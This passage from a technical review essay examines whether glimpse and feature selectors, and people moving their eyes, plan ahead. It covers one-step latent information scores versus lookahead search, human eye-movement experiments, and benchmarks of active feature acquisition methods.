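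The training view also handles failed training badly. Suppose a selector settles on A before it has learned to follow C. Its training scored whole sequences, so on this view it plans, yet it makes the same choices as a greedy selector. Saying that its planning depth is $B$ describes what the training was meant to achieve. Conversely, a selector can become far-sighted even when its training rewards only the next step. A defender could require that the training succeed, but the only way to check this is to look at the selector's choices, which is the horizon view's test.

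Training can also produce more than a habit. Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their main network had three layers of memory units, which it ran through three times before each move, but no explicit model of the game and no built-in search. It solved 99% of new puzzles, compared with 84% for a network designed to run simulations of the game. When Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of puzzles, an improvement that a lookup table would not show.

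These results still leave open whether the network compared possible futures or had learned very good rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of a network of the same design. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the network extended a route towards a target and, when that route turned out to be blocked, replaced it with a longer one. By altering this activity, Bush and colleagues could make the network carry out a different plan.

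This network would pass the simulation view's test, although its training only rewarded results. But in Sokoban the whole board is visible and the result of each push is predictable, whereas a glimpse selector would have to represent several possible results of a look it hasn't taken. The selectors in *BRiG-AFA* and NM-PPG are also much less likely to have learned this kind of search, because their networks make a single pass through two hidden layers for each choice and so can't use extra time.

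## The view that a better one-step score can replace lookahead

A greedy selector fails with patches A, B and C because it scores each patch by what it reveals about the answer, and C reveals nothing about it. Suppose the selector instead scored each patch by what it reveals about the pair (context, answer), where the context is which patch has the answer. The pair has four equally likely values, so there are 2 bits to learn. C provides 1 bit by revealing the context. A provides only 0.5 bits, because its reading is the answer half the time and a random bit otherwise.

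A selector with this score looks at C first. The patch that C indicates is then worth 1 bit and the other patch is worth nothing, so the selector looks at the indicated patch and always answers correctly. It chooses the first glimpse without evaluating a second, so on the score view, greedy selection fails here because of its score, not its short horizon.

### Scoring the hidden cause

Sengupta turns this into a general method. Let $Z$ be a hidden cause that determines the answer and generates the observations, such as the pair (context, answer). If $\psi$ is the record so far and $O_g$ is what glimpse $g$ will show, the latent score of $g$ is the information that $O_g$ carries about the cause:

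$$\mathrm{LIG}(g)=I(Z;O_g\mid\psi).$$

Like information about the answer, it takes one pass over the available glimpses and their possible results.

Sengupta proves that if any plan, however long, is worth more than stopping, then at least one single glimpse has a positive latent score, provided the observations are independent of each other once the cause is fixed. A glimpse that scores zero has the same chance of each result under every cause that is still possible. If every glimpse is like that, independence makes every combination of glimpses like that too, so no sequence can change the belief about the cause, or about the answer that the cause determines. Information about the answer lacks this guarantee. In the three-bit parity problem, for example, each bit alone carries no information about the parity but 1 bit about a cause made up of the three bits.

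The theorem doesn't guarantee that the most useful glimpse will have the highest score. The score also doesn't depend on how many glimpses are left, so with only one left, the selector would still look at C, whereas the budget-specific networks of *BRiG-AFA* would switch to A or B.

Sengupta therefore adds two variants. LIG-stop takes the same glimpses in the same order, but before each one it computes the expected value of continuing and stops if that is no better than answering now. Rollout-LIG uses the compromise described earlier, in which a simple rule makes all the choices after the first; here that rule is LIG-stop. With one glimpse left, Rollout-LIG would choose A or B. Both variants simulate later glimpses, so only the plain latent score is a one-step rule.

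### Results on CUBE-NM

Sengupta's main test used the noiseless version of CUBE-NM, the benchmark task with a context feature and several blocks. There were 51 features, and each selector could measure seven before a separately trained classifier predicted the class. The selector using the plain latent score measured the context first with every fitted model. The other selector used a depth-three search that valued each branch by the chance that one particular classifier would be right at the end of it. When four other classifiers predicted the class from the measurements, accuracy was 95.9% with the latent score and 88.5% with the search, although the search used about 6,600 times as much computation.

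This comparison favors the latent score. With the classifier the search had planned for, the search got 100% and the latent score got 96.0%. The search had tailored its measurements to that classifier, and the 7.4-point gap appeared when the classifier changed. Sengupta also chose this comparison after seeing other results.

Another depth-three search planned for the fitted model's best guess and reached only 80.5%. According to that model, the search's measurements always identified the class, but the classifier often predicted the wrong class from them. In one such case, the search measured the context and four features of the right block, then used its last two measurements on a block that the context had ruled out. The classifier predicted the correct class when the latent score was used instead, which took all six remaining measurements from the right block.

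A cleaner experiment gave every selector the exact model and used no separate classifier. With 21 to 251 features, the latent score always matched the best possible accuracy, which was 75% with three measurements and 100% with seven or fifteen. Its computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. Adding rollout multiplied the computation by up to 40,000 without improving anything, so this one-step score can replace search on this task.

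The noisy version used the scoring from the parity problem (+1, −1, or 0 for declining to answer) and penalized every measurement. The table gives averages over 16 settings. Work is the number of possible results the selector examined.

| Selector | Points per case | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on the answer | 0.000 | 97 |
| Latent score alone | −0.054 | 1,533 |
| Latent score with stopping | 0.043 | 1,573 |
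| Depth two | 0.028 | 14,856 |
| Latent score with stopping and rollout | 0.062 | 61,110 |
| Depth three | 0.065 | 738,271 |

The latent score alone lost points because it always used the whole budget. With stopping and rollout added, it came within 0.003 of depth three, which is within the margin of error, with about a twelfth of the computation. Both selectors scored zero in six of the settings, so the gap was about 0.005 in the other ten, where depth three scored about 0.10. But rollout simulates glimpses to the end of the budget, so this result is better evidence that a good score reduces the computation lookahead needs than that it makes lookahead unnecessary.

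In these tests, the fitted models already had the right structure, with one hidden cause for each combination of class and context. Sengupta also fitted a generic model that had to find the groups within each class by itself. When cross-validation (testing on held-out data) set the number of groups, the latent score reached 89% on the noiseless task and depth three reached 80%. A stricter criterion left only one group per class, which made the hidden cause identical to the answer. The latent score then fell to 43% and depth three to 45%, because the model could no longer represent how the context changes the meaning of the other features, a problem that looking further ahead doesn't fix.

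On nine real datasets with a budget of three, lookahead to depth three did not reliably beat either depth two or the latent score with rollout, so the deeper lookahead provided little benefit for a better score to replace.

### Cutting edges between hypotheses

The idea of improving greedy selection by changing its score is older. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) proposed equivalence-class edge cutting. This method draws an edge between every pair of hypotheses that imply different answers, and weights the edge by the product of their probabilities. A test cuts an edge if its result rules out the hypothesis at either end. The method repeatedly picks the test expected to cut the most edge weight per unit of cost, and stops when no edges remain, since the answer is then certain.

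This score, unlike information about the answer, has diminishing returns, so the expected cost of greedy selection is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times that of the best policy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis.

Golovin and colleagues also prove that every greedy rule that uses only the probabilities of the answers, including information gain, can do very badly. In their construction with 1,024 possible answers, one test reveals nothing about the answer by itself but makes ten other tests informative, so 11 tests are enough. A greedy rule of this kind either checks the answers one at a time, which takes over 500 tests on average, or repeats useless tests forever. Edge cutting and a latent score on the individual hypotheses both take 11 tests.

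Edge cutting does less well with A, B and C. If the hypotheses are the eight complete states of the image, A cuts 13 of the 16 edges and C cuts 12, so the selector starts with A and reaches only 75% accuracy in two glimpses. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which allows about ten glimpses on a problem with only three patches.

The result changes if the hypotheses are the four (context, answer) pairs. Looking at A is then a noisy test, because a pair doesn't determine what A shows when A is the coin flip. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) extends edge cutting to noisy tests with a score called ECED. ECED scores C at three of the four edges and A at two, so the selector looks at C first. In Sengupta's experiments on CUBE-NM, ECED with rollout did about as well as the latent score with rollout.

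### When the hidden cause includes too much

We can add a fourth patch, D, which shows one of four equally likely colours and has nothing to do with the answer. Someone modelling these images might reasonably include D's colour in the hidden cause. D then has a latent score of 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for C and 0.5 for A. With two glimpses, the selector looks at D, then at C, and has to guess the answer. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as with no glimpses.

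Rollout recovers only half of the loss. When rollout tries C, the latent score chooses D as the next glimpse, so C appears to be worth 50%. Rollout therefore starts with A or B and gets 75%. Edge cutting on complete states also chooses D first, because D cuts 15 of every 16 edges. It then looks at A and reaches 75%. A depth-two search gets 100% whether or not the cause includes D's colour.

Sengupta proves that the difference is general. Moving the randomness of an observation into the hidden cause changes neither the probability of any record nor the probability of the answer given that record. Exact lookahead depends only on those probabilities, so its values stay the same, but the latent score can change completely. Suppose that the answer is the parity of two fair bits, an irrelevant patch has four possible values, and the selector has two glimpses, each with a penalty of $c$, where $c$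 is at most 0.5. LIG-stop and Rollout-LIG both earn $1-2c$ if the hidden cause is just the two bits, and 0 if it also includes the irrelevant patch. Depth-two lookahead earns $1-2c$ in both cases.

The losses were also large in the noisy version of CUBE-NM. Including an irrelevant eight-valued feature in the cause lowered what Rollout-LIG earned by 0.036 points, more than half. The problem doesn't require a new feature. When Sengupta moved the noise of the three most uncertain existing features into the cause, both variants stopped immediately with all 160 fitted models and earned nothing.

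Golovin and colleagues had described a similar failure in which every test is about a real hypothesis. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses, 99 of which imply the same answer, and each test checks one hypothesis. Testing the remaining hypothesis settles the answer immediately. But all 100 tests give the same information about which hypothesis is true, so a selector that scores tests by that information may need about 50 tests on average.

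The latent score also failed on context parity, where a context glimpse shows which block of bits determines the answer. Sengupta's fitted models used all the features as the cause, so every glimpse scored about the same. LIG-stop averaged 0.07 points and Rollout-LIG 0.38, compared with 0.78 for a search over the full budget. Errors in the fitted models explain part of LIG-stop's shortfall. LIG-stop matched the full search, with between a nineteenth and a fifth of the work, when it used the true probabilities and a cause containing only the context, the bits of the selected block and the answer.

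Making the cause even smaller would bring back the original problem. If the cause were only the context and the answer, the selector would look at the context first, but then no single bit of the selected block would have a positive score. The theorem's condition fails because the bits are not independent given the context and the answer. A good cause includes everything that makes the observations depend on each other, and as little else as possible.

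It is unclear how often a fitted model would include too much. Sengupta added three irrelevant features with a shared hidden state to the noisy task and let cross-validation choose the size of the cause. The latent score never picked one of these features first in 160 fits, which suggests that the problem arises mainly when the cause is oversized or built by hand. Checking the score against exact lookahead values also avoids the problem, but the check that fully recovered the loss took 1.58 times as much work as depth-three search.

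### Who did the lookahead?

One reading of these results, that a selector with a latent score only reacts and its designer did the planning, doesn't fit the cross-validated models. Nobody told the fitting procedure which feature was the context or what order to measure things in. It found a useful cause by looking for groups that predicted the data well. The argument for the reading is that the causes with and without D's colour describe the images equally well. The reason to leave the colour out is that it will never help with the answer, and whoever chose the cause worked that out, not the selector.

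The other reading is that the score itself can account for later glimpses. If a simple formula gave the value $V_{h-1}$ of every belief a glimpse might produce, looking one step ahead would be enough. *Optimal and Efficient Binary Questioning for Human-in-the-Loop Annotation* (2023) describes a case where such a formula exists. The task is to identify one of several possibilities by asking yes-or-no questions, with no restriction on which ones, and every probability is a power of one half. Entropy then equals the average number of questions the best strategy still needs. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, both are 1.75. Choosing the question that leaves the least entropy is therefore optimal at every step.

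The same thing happens with A, B and C. The pair (context, answer) starts with 2 bits of entropy, and the best policy needs two glimpses to be certain of the answer. After C, 1 bit and one glimpse remain; after A, 1.5 bits and an average of 1.5 glimpses remain. Including D's colour raises the starting entropy to 4 bits, but the best policy still needs two glimpses. The latent score works with A, B and C because the entropy of the cause in bits happens to equal the average number of glimpses still needed, and it fails when the two no longer match.

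There are also problems where an early question can't make later ones more valuable. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) studies how to learn a person's preferences by asking which of several options they like best. Because people answer somewhat unpredictably, each question can yield at most a fixed amount of information, $C$, and $K$ questions at most $KC$. A greedy rule that gets $C$ from every question is therefore optimal for any number of questions. The proof assumes that a question yielding $C$ is always available, which rules out anything like a context glimpse.

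*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) covers a related problem, choosing where to sample an expensive function to find its maximum. In the few special cases where researchers could compute the best multi-step policy, one-step rules did almost as well. The tutorial leaves open whether looking further ahead would help much in other practical problems. In the main example of *Leveraged Learning* (2026), greedy questioning is as good as the best plan for any number of questions. But with other starting probabilities, "a question worth little now may unlock a cascade later", and a one-step score could miss that later value.

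Some one-step scores don't require anyone to choose a hidden cause. Aronsson and colleagues describe one that measures how much information about the answer a glimpse would add, on average, if the selector had already taken all the others. D scores 0 because it never adds any. A, B and C tie at 0.5 bits. With three patches instead of two, C would score 0.69 bits and each patch 0.33, so the selector would start with C. But if the image contained two copies of C, neither would add anything once the other had been taken, so both would score 0. Aronsson and colleagues call this approach naive because it ignores costs. They still class it as non-myopic, although it never compares sequences of glimpses.

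The case for calling such selectors planners is weakest when the budget changes, because a selector using the plain latent score chooses C even when there is no second glimpse to make use of what C shows.

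## Do people plan their eye movements?

Hoppe and Rothkopf provide the most direct evidence that people can choose one eye movement partly for the sake of the next. They compared where people looked first when they had time for one look and when they had time for two.

### One look or two

Sixteen people had to decide whether an irregular shape on a screen contained a small striped disc. The outline was always visible, but the texture inside it, and the disc if there was one, appeared only within 6.5 degrees (about 6 cm on the screen) of where an eye tracker showed they were looking. Half the trials had a disc. It was easy to see once it appeared, and people noticed it 98.2% of the time.

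At the start of each trial, the person looked at a cross to one side of the shape. They saw the shape from there for 750 milliseconds before the cross disappeared and they could begin. The search then lasted either 250 milliseconds, enough for one fixation, or about 550, enough for two. Each person did four blocks of 100 trials, either two short blocks and then two long ones or the reverse, so they always knew how many fixations they would get.

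Hoppe and Rothkopf generated random shapes and used two models to pick four of them. Both models choose fixations that cover as much of the shape as possible, but the greedy model chooses them one at a time and the planning model chooses two together. The models start in the same place on two of the shapes, but on the other two the planning model starts somewhere else when it has two fixations.

People's first fixations differed between the short and long blocks only on the shapes where the planning model predicted a difference, and they shifted in the predicted direction. The shift was slightly smaller than predicted, so Hoppe and Rothkopf added to both models a penalty for long eye movements, a blurred view of the outline away from the gaze, and the eye's tendency to land short of its target. According to the fitted planning model, people would give up 0.34 percentage points in their chance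 of detection to shorten an eye movement by one degree, and their eye movements landed 3.2% short. The greedy model's fitted penalty was twice as high, at 0.69 points per degree, and the model still fitted much worse.

The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises adjustable parameters. By the paper's convention, a difference of more than 4.6 is decisive. The planning model was better by 139, and even with no fitted parameters it was better than the greedy model with all its additions by 59.

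A general effect of time pressure, such as hastier first movements in the short blocks, should have appeared on all four shapes. But the two control shapes are weaker evidence than they seem. Each had two separate parts, and people with only one fixation used different strategies on them. Hoppe and Rothkopf kept only the most common strategy for each shape, discarding about a tenth of the remaining trials. They then compared the first fixations and found no shift.

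### Could a habit explain the shift?

The same four shapes were repeated throughout, and the durations came in long blocks. If the shapes appeared equally often, each person saw each shape about 50 times at each duration. People could have learned where to look first for each of the eight combinations of shape and duration, much as the two-entry table for the shelf stores a first look for each budget.

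To learn this, participants would have needed some sign of how well they were doing. Hoppe and Rothkopf describe no feedback on whether answers were right, but participants knew when they had found the target. Learning from that alone would have been slow. Suppose the planned pair of fixations finds the target 90% of the time and the greedy pair 80%. Each shape had a target in about 25 long trials. A participant who tried each pair on half of those trials would measure the 10-point difference with a standard error of 14 points.

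People could learn more from the texture, because it showed them on every trial, with or without a target, how much of the shape each look covered. Someone who began in the middle and saw that one more look could not cover both ends might change their approach after a few trials.

Hoppe and Rothkopf point out that people adopted the strategy after only three to five practice trials, which took about a minute. But their analysis uses landing positions averaged over the blocks, so it doesn't show whether the shift was there the first time someone saw a shape. Even an immediate shift would rule out only a habit learned for that shape. People have spent their lives looking over things too large for one fixation, and they may have a general habit of starting near one end when they have time to reach the other.

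### A one-look choice that people get wrong

Morvan and Maloney, whose observers never adapted their strategy, tested a simpler decision. Three squares stood in a row, and the observer made a single eye movement to one of them. A dot then appeared near the top or bottom of the left or right square, never the middle one, and the observer earned money for saying which. From the middle, the left and right squares are equally far away. From one side, the dot is either easy to see or twice as far away as it would be from the middle. If it is too far away to see, the observer has to guess, so looking to one side gives about 75% accuracy. The middle is therefore the better choice until the squares are so far apart that accuracy from the middle falls below 75%.

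Four observers did this with varying spacing and two with varying sizes. Each had a bias towards the middle or the sides, which stayed the same at every spacing and size. Their choices lowered their expected winnings by 9% on average. When Morvan and Maloney told them which square to look at, they earned about the model's maximum, so their eyesight was good enough for the better strategy.

Hoppe and Rothkopf suggest that some earlier findings of suboptimal search, including this one, may need to be reexamined, because a person who plans ahead can seem suboptimal compared with a greedy model. But planning ahead can't explain this result. Each trial allowed only one eye movement, so the greedy choice and the planned choice were the same, and people failed to make it.

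It seems odd that people could choose well two looks ahead but not one. One possible reason is that the tasks required different knowledge. In the shape task, the screen showed exactly how far each look reached. In the task with three squares, people had to predict how well they would see a dot from a given distance, which requires an observation model of their own eyesight. But a lack of knowledge may not be the reason. In *Inefficient Eye Movements*, James, Reuther and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people estimated their chances of hitting a target with a throw quite accurately. Yet people also fail to adapt when choosing where to stand to throw a beanbag into one of two hoops without knowing which will be the target.

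The two experiments also differed in how much opportunity they gave people to learn. Morvan and Maloney gave no feedback and mixed the spacings at random to stop people from learning by trial and error which choice worked best. The shape task used repeated shapes, long blocks and visible results. A habit would therefore explain both findings, since people adapted only in the experiment that let them learn.

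James and colleagues tested whether feedback and motivation would help people choose better where to look. They turned the task with three squares into a game in which 18 people won fish for a penguin, and the screen turned green or red after every answer. The players answered more accurately than 12 people who had done the task without the game, but they didn't choose where to look any better. Feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough, though people might still learn if the same spacing came up many times in a row.

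### Efficient search without planning

In a longer search, people can do well with very little information about what they have already seen. In *Human search for a target on a textured background*, Clarke, Green and colleagues (2016) asked nine people to find a small dent in a rough surface. They compared these searches with those of a model that has no memory of where it has looked and chooses each eye movement at random from those that people had made from the same part of the image. The model needed about as many fixations as people did. The only clear difference was on the smoothest surfaces, where the model took half a fixation more. It also matched the results of seven people in an earlier experiment.

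This model is built on the directions and distances people tend to move their eyes, so it doesn't show that aimless looking is efficient. Najemnik and Geisler had tried a searcher that fixated places completely at random, and it was far slower than people. The new model removes only the connection between each eye movement and what the person had seen earlier in that search. If people had been relying heavily on that information, removing it should have made the search much slower. But a uniform texture offers few clues about where to look next, so a planner had little to exploit.

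Clarke and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from searching which eye movements and sequences tend to work. Such a habit could count as planning on the training view if the success of whole searches shaped it. It would not count on the simulation view, and on the horizon view we would need evidence that the first movement depends on how many will follow.

*Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* presents people as making more use of what they have seen. Its model chooses each fixation greedily, by information gain. Ten students searched for a faint striped patch in noise; four provided data for fitting the model and the other six for testing it. Without further limits, the model keeps jumping between opposite sides of the display, because the regions it has not yet examined are expected to provide the most information. People make shorter movements. Adding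 limits, including a memory of about eight fixations, brought the model closer to human behaviour and raised the median length of a successful search only from seven fixations to eight.

The study did not compare this model with one that plans two fixations ahead. The model's success suggests that people keep track of where the target might be, but it provides no evidence about whether they plan beyond the next fixation.

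How efficient people appear also depends on how researchers measure their eyesight. Najemnik and Geisler told observers where the target might appear during those measurements. Clarke and colleagues did not, because they found that knowing the location makes a faint target easier to detect than it would be in a real search. But when *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* measured eyesight without telling observers the location, even the optimal model searched more slowly than people, so those measurements must have underestimated what people could see while searching. If a model makes as many fixations as people do, that is therefore only weak evidence that people use its strategy.

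### Task, time and the cost of moving

Some of the disagreement arises because the tasks differ in whether later looks can make up for a poor first one. On the shelf with four compartments, a third look would let a greedy selector cover the end it had missed. Similarly, people searching for a dent or a striped patch could keep looking after a bad choice. In the long blocks of the shape task, however, people knew they would not get a third fixation, so a badly placed first one could leave part of the shape unseen.

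People also have to know how much time they have. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (Clarke, Nowakowska and Hunt, 2019) describes an experiment by Araujo and colleagues that hid a letter T in one of two clusters of Ls. The brightness of the clusters showed which one had an 80% chance of containing the T. The display lasted only 500 milliseconds, so the best strategy was to look at the more likely cluster first. Five of the six participants tended to look at the nearer cluster first and then move to the other, but the display had gone by the time their eyes reached it.

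A dislike of long eye movements can't fully explain this. Choosing the less likely cluster lowers the chance of looking in the right place by 60 points. At the shape task's rate of 0.34 points per degree, that would be worthwhile only if it shortened the movement by about 176 degrees. Rothkopf and Hayhoe report a similarly low rate from a task in which people watched two places for a brief event and gave up about 1.55 points of detection for each shift of gaze they avoided. Araujo's participants may have wrongly expected to reach both clusters, in which case starting with the nearer one would have been a reasonable plan. In the shape task, by contrast, practice trials ensured that each person could complete two fixations in the time allowed.

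Averages can also hide large differences in how people search. The review by Clarke and colleagues includes an experiment with displays that were easy to search on one side and hard on the other. People could see a target on the easy side out of the corner of their eye, so they had no reason to look there. On average, they divided their fixations between the two sides as a random searcher would, but about a third were close to the best strategy and another third did worse than random. When 64 people did this task and two other search tasks, how well someone chose where to look on one task did not predict well how they would do on another, although earlier work had found each task's results to be stable over time. The model comparison in the shape task pooled its 16 subjects, so we can't tell from it how many of them planned, or whether the same people would plan in a different search.

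### Preparing a sequence and choosing it

*The programming of sequences of saccades* (McSorley, Gilchrist and McCloy, 2019) showed that the brain can prepare several saccades (the rapid eye movements between fixations) at once. Eighteen people looked at seven numbered dots in order. On some trials they could see all seven from the start, and on others only the next five, three or one, with new dots appearing as their eyes moved. The more dots they could see, up to all seven, the faster they finished. They made fewer saccades and paused for less time between them, though the pauses were not reliably shorter with seven dots than with five.

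The numbers showed people where to look, so the experiment did not test how they choose. *Saccades toward the target are planned as sequences* (2014) looked for prepared sequences in a real search. In one experiment, the display could change during the first saccade, and people's ability to abandon the path they had apparently prepared depended on how quickly they could process the change. A second experiment found that a prepared path could include at least three destinations. *Inferential eye movement control while following dynamic gaze* reports that people who follow another person's gaze in a video also sometimes prepare a movement back to that person's face at the same time as the first movement away from it.

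Studies of preparation show how many eye movements are ready in advance, but not whether a later one influenced the choice of the first. With two looks at the shelf, a greedy selector could choose the middle pair of compartments, then one of the ends, and prepare both movements before making either, even though the second look had no effect on the choice of the first. Conversely, someone could start with the left half because they expect to look at the right half next, without yet having prepared the second movement.

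### Looking ahead while walking

Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe research that recorded the gaze and body movements of people walking over rough ground and reconstructed the terrain in three dimensions. The walkers looked at ground they would reach in about 1.5 seconds. On more difficult ground they slowed down, took shorter steps and looked closer to their feet, so they still looked about 1.5 seconds ahead. They also chose paths that were flatter than neighbouring paths over about five steps. They took longer routes to avoid climbing up and down, and how much longer depended on their leg length.

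Choosing a path over five steps counts as planning on the horizon view, but it is a plan for where to put the feet, not where to look. The 1.5 seconds is how far ahead the walkers look, not how many glimpses they take into account when choosing where to look. At three or four fixations a second, a walker makes about five fixations in that time, and each could be a greedy choice of the spot that matters most for the coming steps. Rothkopf and Hayhoe regard the constant lookahead as a clear sign of planning, but they leave open how many gaze shifts people plan ahead.

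How far ahead people look also varies with the activity. *Just-in-time* studied unfamiliar tasks with no fixed order of actions. People searched more at the start of more complex tasks, but the fixations that directed and guided an action came just before it.

In two experiments from 2026, gaze also preceded action. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, people studied a map-like display before moving through it. At first they made long, quick eye movements between prominent places such as the goals. Their fixations then became longer and closer to the path they eventually took. This pattern is consistent with sketching a route and then filling in the details. The looking helps people plan the route, but this doesn't show whether they also planned the order of their looks. In *Anticipatory gaze in a reaching-and-grasping task when target movement direction is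 uncertain*, people reached for an object that was about to move. Those who looked further ahead before it moved needed smaller eye movements to catch up with it. The study attributes this anticipation to learning which movements were likely, so people can look in the right place early without comparing possible sequences of looks.

### Matching behaviour and finding the mechanism

In the shape task, people had a planning depth of two in at least some searches. The task can't show whether they are capable of a depth of three, because nobody had more than two fixations. It also can't show that they simulated anything, because any process that puts the first fixation in the same places would fit the data as well as the planning model does, whether it compares pairs of fixations, recalls what worked before or applies a rule about starting near one end.

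Researchers who use such models often make no claim about the mental process behind eye movements. According to the review by Clarke and colleagues, Najemnik and Geisler did not consider their ideal searcher a plausible mechanism and expected people to use simpler rules with similar results. *Modeling Adaptive Visual Search in Semantically Hierarchical Layouts* (2026) trains a policy to search screen layouts under human limits on sight and memory. It assumes that a well-adapted policy will behave roughly as people do, but not that people acquire theirs the same way. *Covert-attention shifting superseded* (2026) instead represents search strategies as explicit rules that instructions and practice can change. It would be easy to write such a rule for picking a different starting point when there is time for two looks.

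The shape task was especially easy to do without simulation. As in the shelf example, either the first fixation ended the search or the person looked next at the place they had intended from the start. Hoppe and Rothkopf note that their experiment therefore can't distinguish a list of fixations chosen in advance from a branching plan. People could have chosen both places while they looked at the outline for 750 milliseconds, without predicting what either fixation would reveal. None of these search experiments included a context glimpse like patch C, where choosing both places in advance would not have worked.

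## Do trained glimpse selectors look ahead?

Researchers know exactly how a machine's glimpse selector learned to choose, whereas they have to guess how a person's strategy for looking came about. A selector trained on scores for whole sequences of glimpses counts as a planner on the training view, but it may still not choose early glimpses for the sake of later ones. Tests on feature acquisition show that such training sometimes, but not always, produces this foresight. Most current vision systems aren't trained for foresight.

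### Ten methods on the same data

*AFABench* compares ten methods for choosing features on 13 datasets, four of which are versions of the artificial CUBE task. Three methods are greedy and pick the feature they expect to be most informative about the answer. Four use reinforcement learning. One, AACO, looks for a useful group of features, and the last two measure the same fixed list of features in every case.

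All ten methods pass their measurements to the same classifier, so differences in accuracy come from the choice of features. With a hard budget, every method uses all of it in every case. The soft-budget tests leave out the fixed lists, which can't stop early, and Opportunistic Learning, whose rewards are never negative, so stopping early never increases its total reward.

The reinforcement-learning methods all add up rewards over the whole sequence with a discount of 1, but they use different rewards. JAFA receives one reward at the end, based on the final answer. Opportunistic Learning rewards changes in the predicted probabilities. ODIN rewards the probability given to the correct class after every feature. One of ODIN's two versions also uses a generative model to produce extra training sequences, much as Dyna-Q trains on simulated moves, but neither version simulates anything when choosing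 a feature.

ODIN's running total favors a context glimpse less than a reward given only at the end would. In the example with patches A, B and C, starting with C gives the right answer an average probability of 50% after one glimpse and 100% after two, for a total of 1.5. Starting with A gives 62.5% and then 75%, for a total of 1.375. C still scores higher, but its lead is 0.125, half the 0.25 it would be if only the final probability counted.

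### Which methods measured the context?

On CUBE-NM with five blocks and no noise, the best policy measures the context first and never needs more than four measurements. *AFABench* plots the features that four of the methods measured at each step under a hard budget. Opportunistic Learning regularly measured the context, though not always first. JAFA and AACO never measured it, though AACO still performed well. GDFS, a greedy method, sometimes measured it.

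JAFA probably failed where Opportunistic Learning succeeded because of how it was trained. JAFA had to learn from one number per sequence, while Opportunistic Learning got feedback after every feature. The rewards don't explain the difference. The best policy maximises JAFA's reward. Opportunistic Learning's reward is cruder and couldn't separate A from C in the small example, but with five blocks it also favours the context, because a feature from a random block usually comes from an inactive one and hardly changes the probabilities. Both methods had the same 10,000 batches of training data, and most of their settings came from the original papers. More training or better tuning might have changed the result, since NM-PPG did learn to take the context first on this task.

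JAFA did show some foresight on another task. In CUBE-NUC, ten of the features have duplicates that are equally informative but cost twice as much. With a hard budget, JAFA's reward doesn't include cost, so choosing the cheaper feature helps only by leaving more of the budget for later. JAFA learned to choose the cheaper features when the budget was small, but not when it was larger. Opportunistic Learning chose them at every budget, but this didn't require foresight, because its reward for each feature is divided by the feature's cost.

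GDFS's use of the context was almost certainly an accident. *AFABench* attributes it to randomness and instability in training, and a calculation of the exact gains supports this. GDFS measured the context when its budget was three, but a greedy selector that estimated its gains correctly would never do so within three steps. At first, the context would have no value to such a selector. After one reading of 0.5, the context would be worth 0.08 bits and the same feature in the next block 0.22 bits. After two such readings, the values would be 0.16 and 0.27 bits.

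AACO beats greedy selection on CUBE-NM without using the context. The proof behind the benchmark suggests one way a selector could do this. Four of the ten features in each block tie for the highest immediate gain, but two of them leave an easier problem. With five blocks, a greedy selector needs 8.1 measurements on average if it starts with one of the better two, and 9.8 if it starts with one of the other two. A selector that looked further ahead could choose one of the better two, but it would still need far more than the best policy's 3.25 measurements. It isn't clear that this is how AACO gained its advantage.

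The budget also affects how much we can infer when a selector doesn't measure the context. With five measurements, a selector that measures the context first can always identify the class, whereas by my calculation a greedy one is right just under half the time.

With a budget of 14, the greedy selector also finishes in nearly every case, so the context no longer matters much. Opportunistic Learning measured the context less consistently as its budget grew, which may only mean that doing so helped less. The non-greedy methods had a smaller advantage with hard budgets than with soft ones. *AFABench* suggests that a hard budget may sometimes be too small for the best policy, but on this task that applies only to budgets below four. It seems more likely that none of the methods had reliably learned the best policy.

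We therefore can't tell whether a selector looks ahead from a label such as "non-myopic" or from one suggestive choice. JAFA was trained to look ahead but missed the context, which GDFS sometimes measured even though it was trained greedily. Even Opportunistic Learning's choices are incomplete evidence, because the plots combine many cases and don't show whether it then measured the block that the context indicated. It had the best accuracy of any method on this task at small budgets, which suggests that it often did.

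### Real data with little to plan for

On the real datasets, greedy methods were often among the best with a soft budget. AACO had a clear advantage on ACTG, a clinical-trial dataset, and on Fashion-MNIST. The reinforcement-learning methods generally didn't match AACO, except for JAFA on predicting deaths in intensive care. Results for several of them also varied widely between runs.

With a hard budget, one of the fixed lists was among the best methods for diabetes, bank marketing and intensive care. If a fixed list does as well as anything else, early results are of little use in choosing later features, so a branching plan gains little. AACO's advantage on ACTG may also have come from finding features that work well together rather than from branching, since in the hard-budget tests it measured the features in nearly the same order every time.

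NM-PPG's hard-budget results on real data were similar. Neither study shows that lookahead never helps on real problems. A dataset contains only the features someone chose to record, and these may not include a test whose sole purpose is to select another test.

### Learning to see and learning where to look

An image model has to learn to interpret its glimpses as well as choose them. Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *CanViT*. Their network keeps a memory grid covering the whole scene and updates it after each glimpse, which is a square crop of any size, resized to 128 by 128 pixels. They first trained the network on a billion random glimpses to reconstruct what an existing vision model, DINOv3, computes from the full image. They then froze the network and trained separate ones to choose its glimpses.

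The task was to label each part of a scene as wall, sky, car and so on. Each sequence began with a view of the whole scene, followed by four close-ups chosen from 512 possibilities. The reward for a close-up was the fraction by which it reduced the labelling loss, and the discount was 0. One version used Q-learning to predict the immediate reward of every close-up, then chose the one with the highest predicted reward. This is greedy selection, with a learned estimate in place of a calculation over possible observations.

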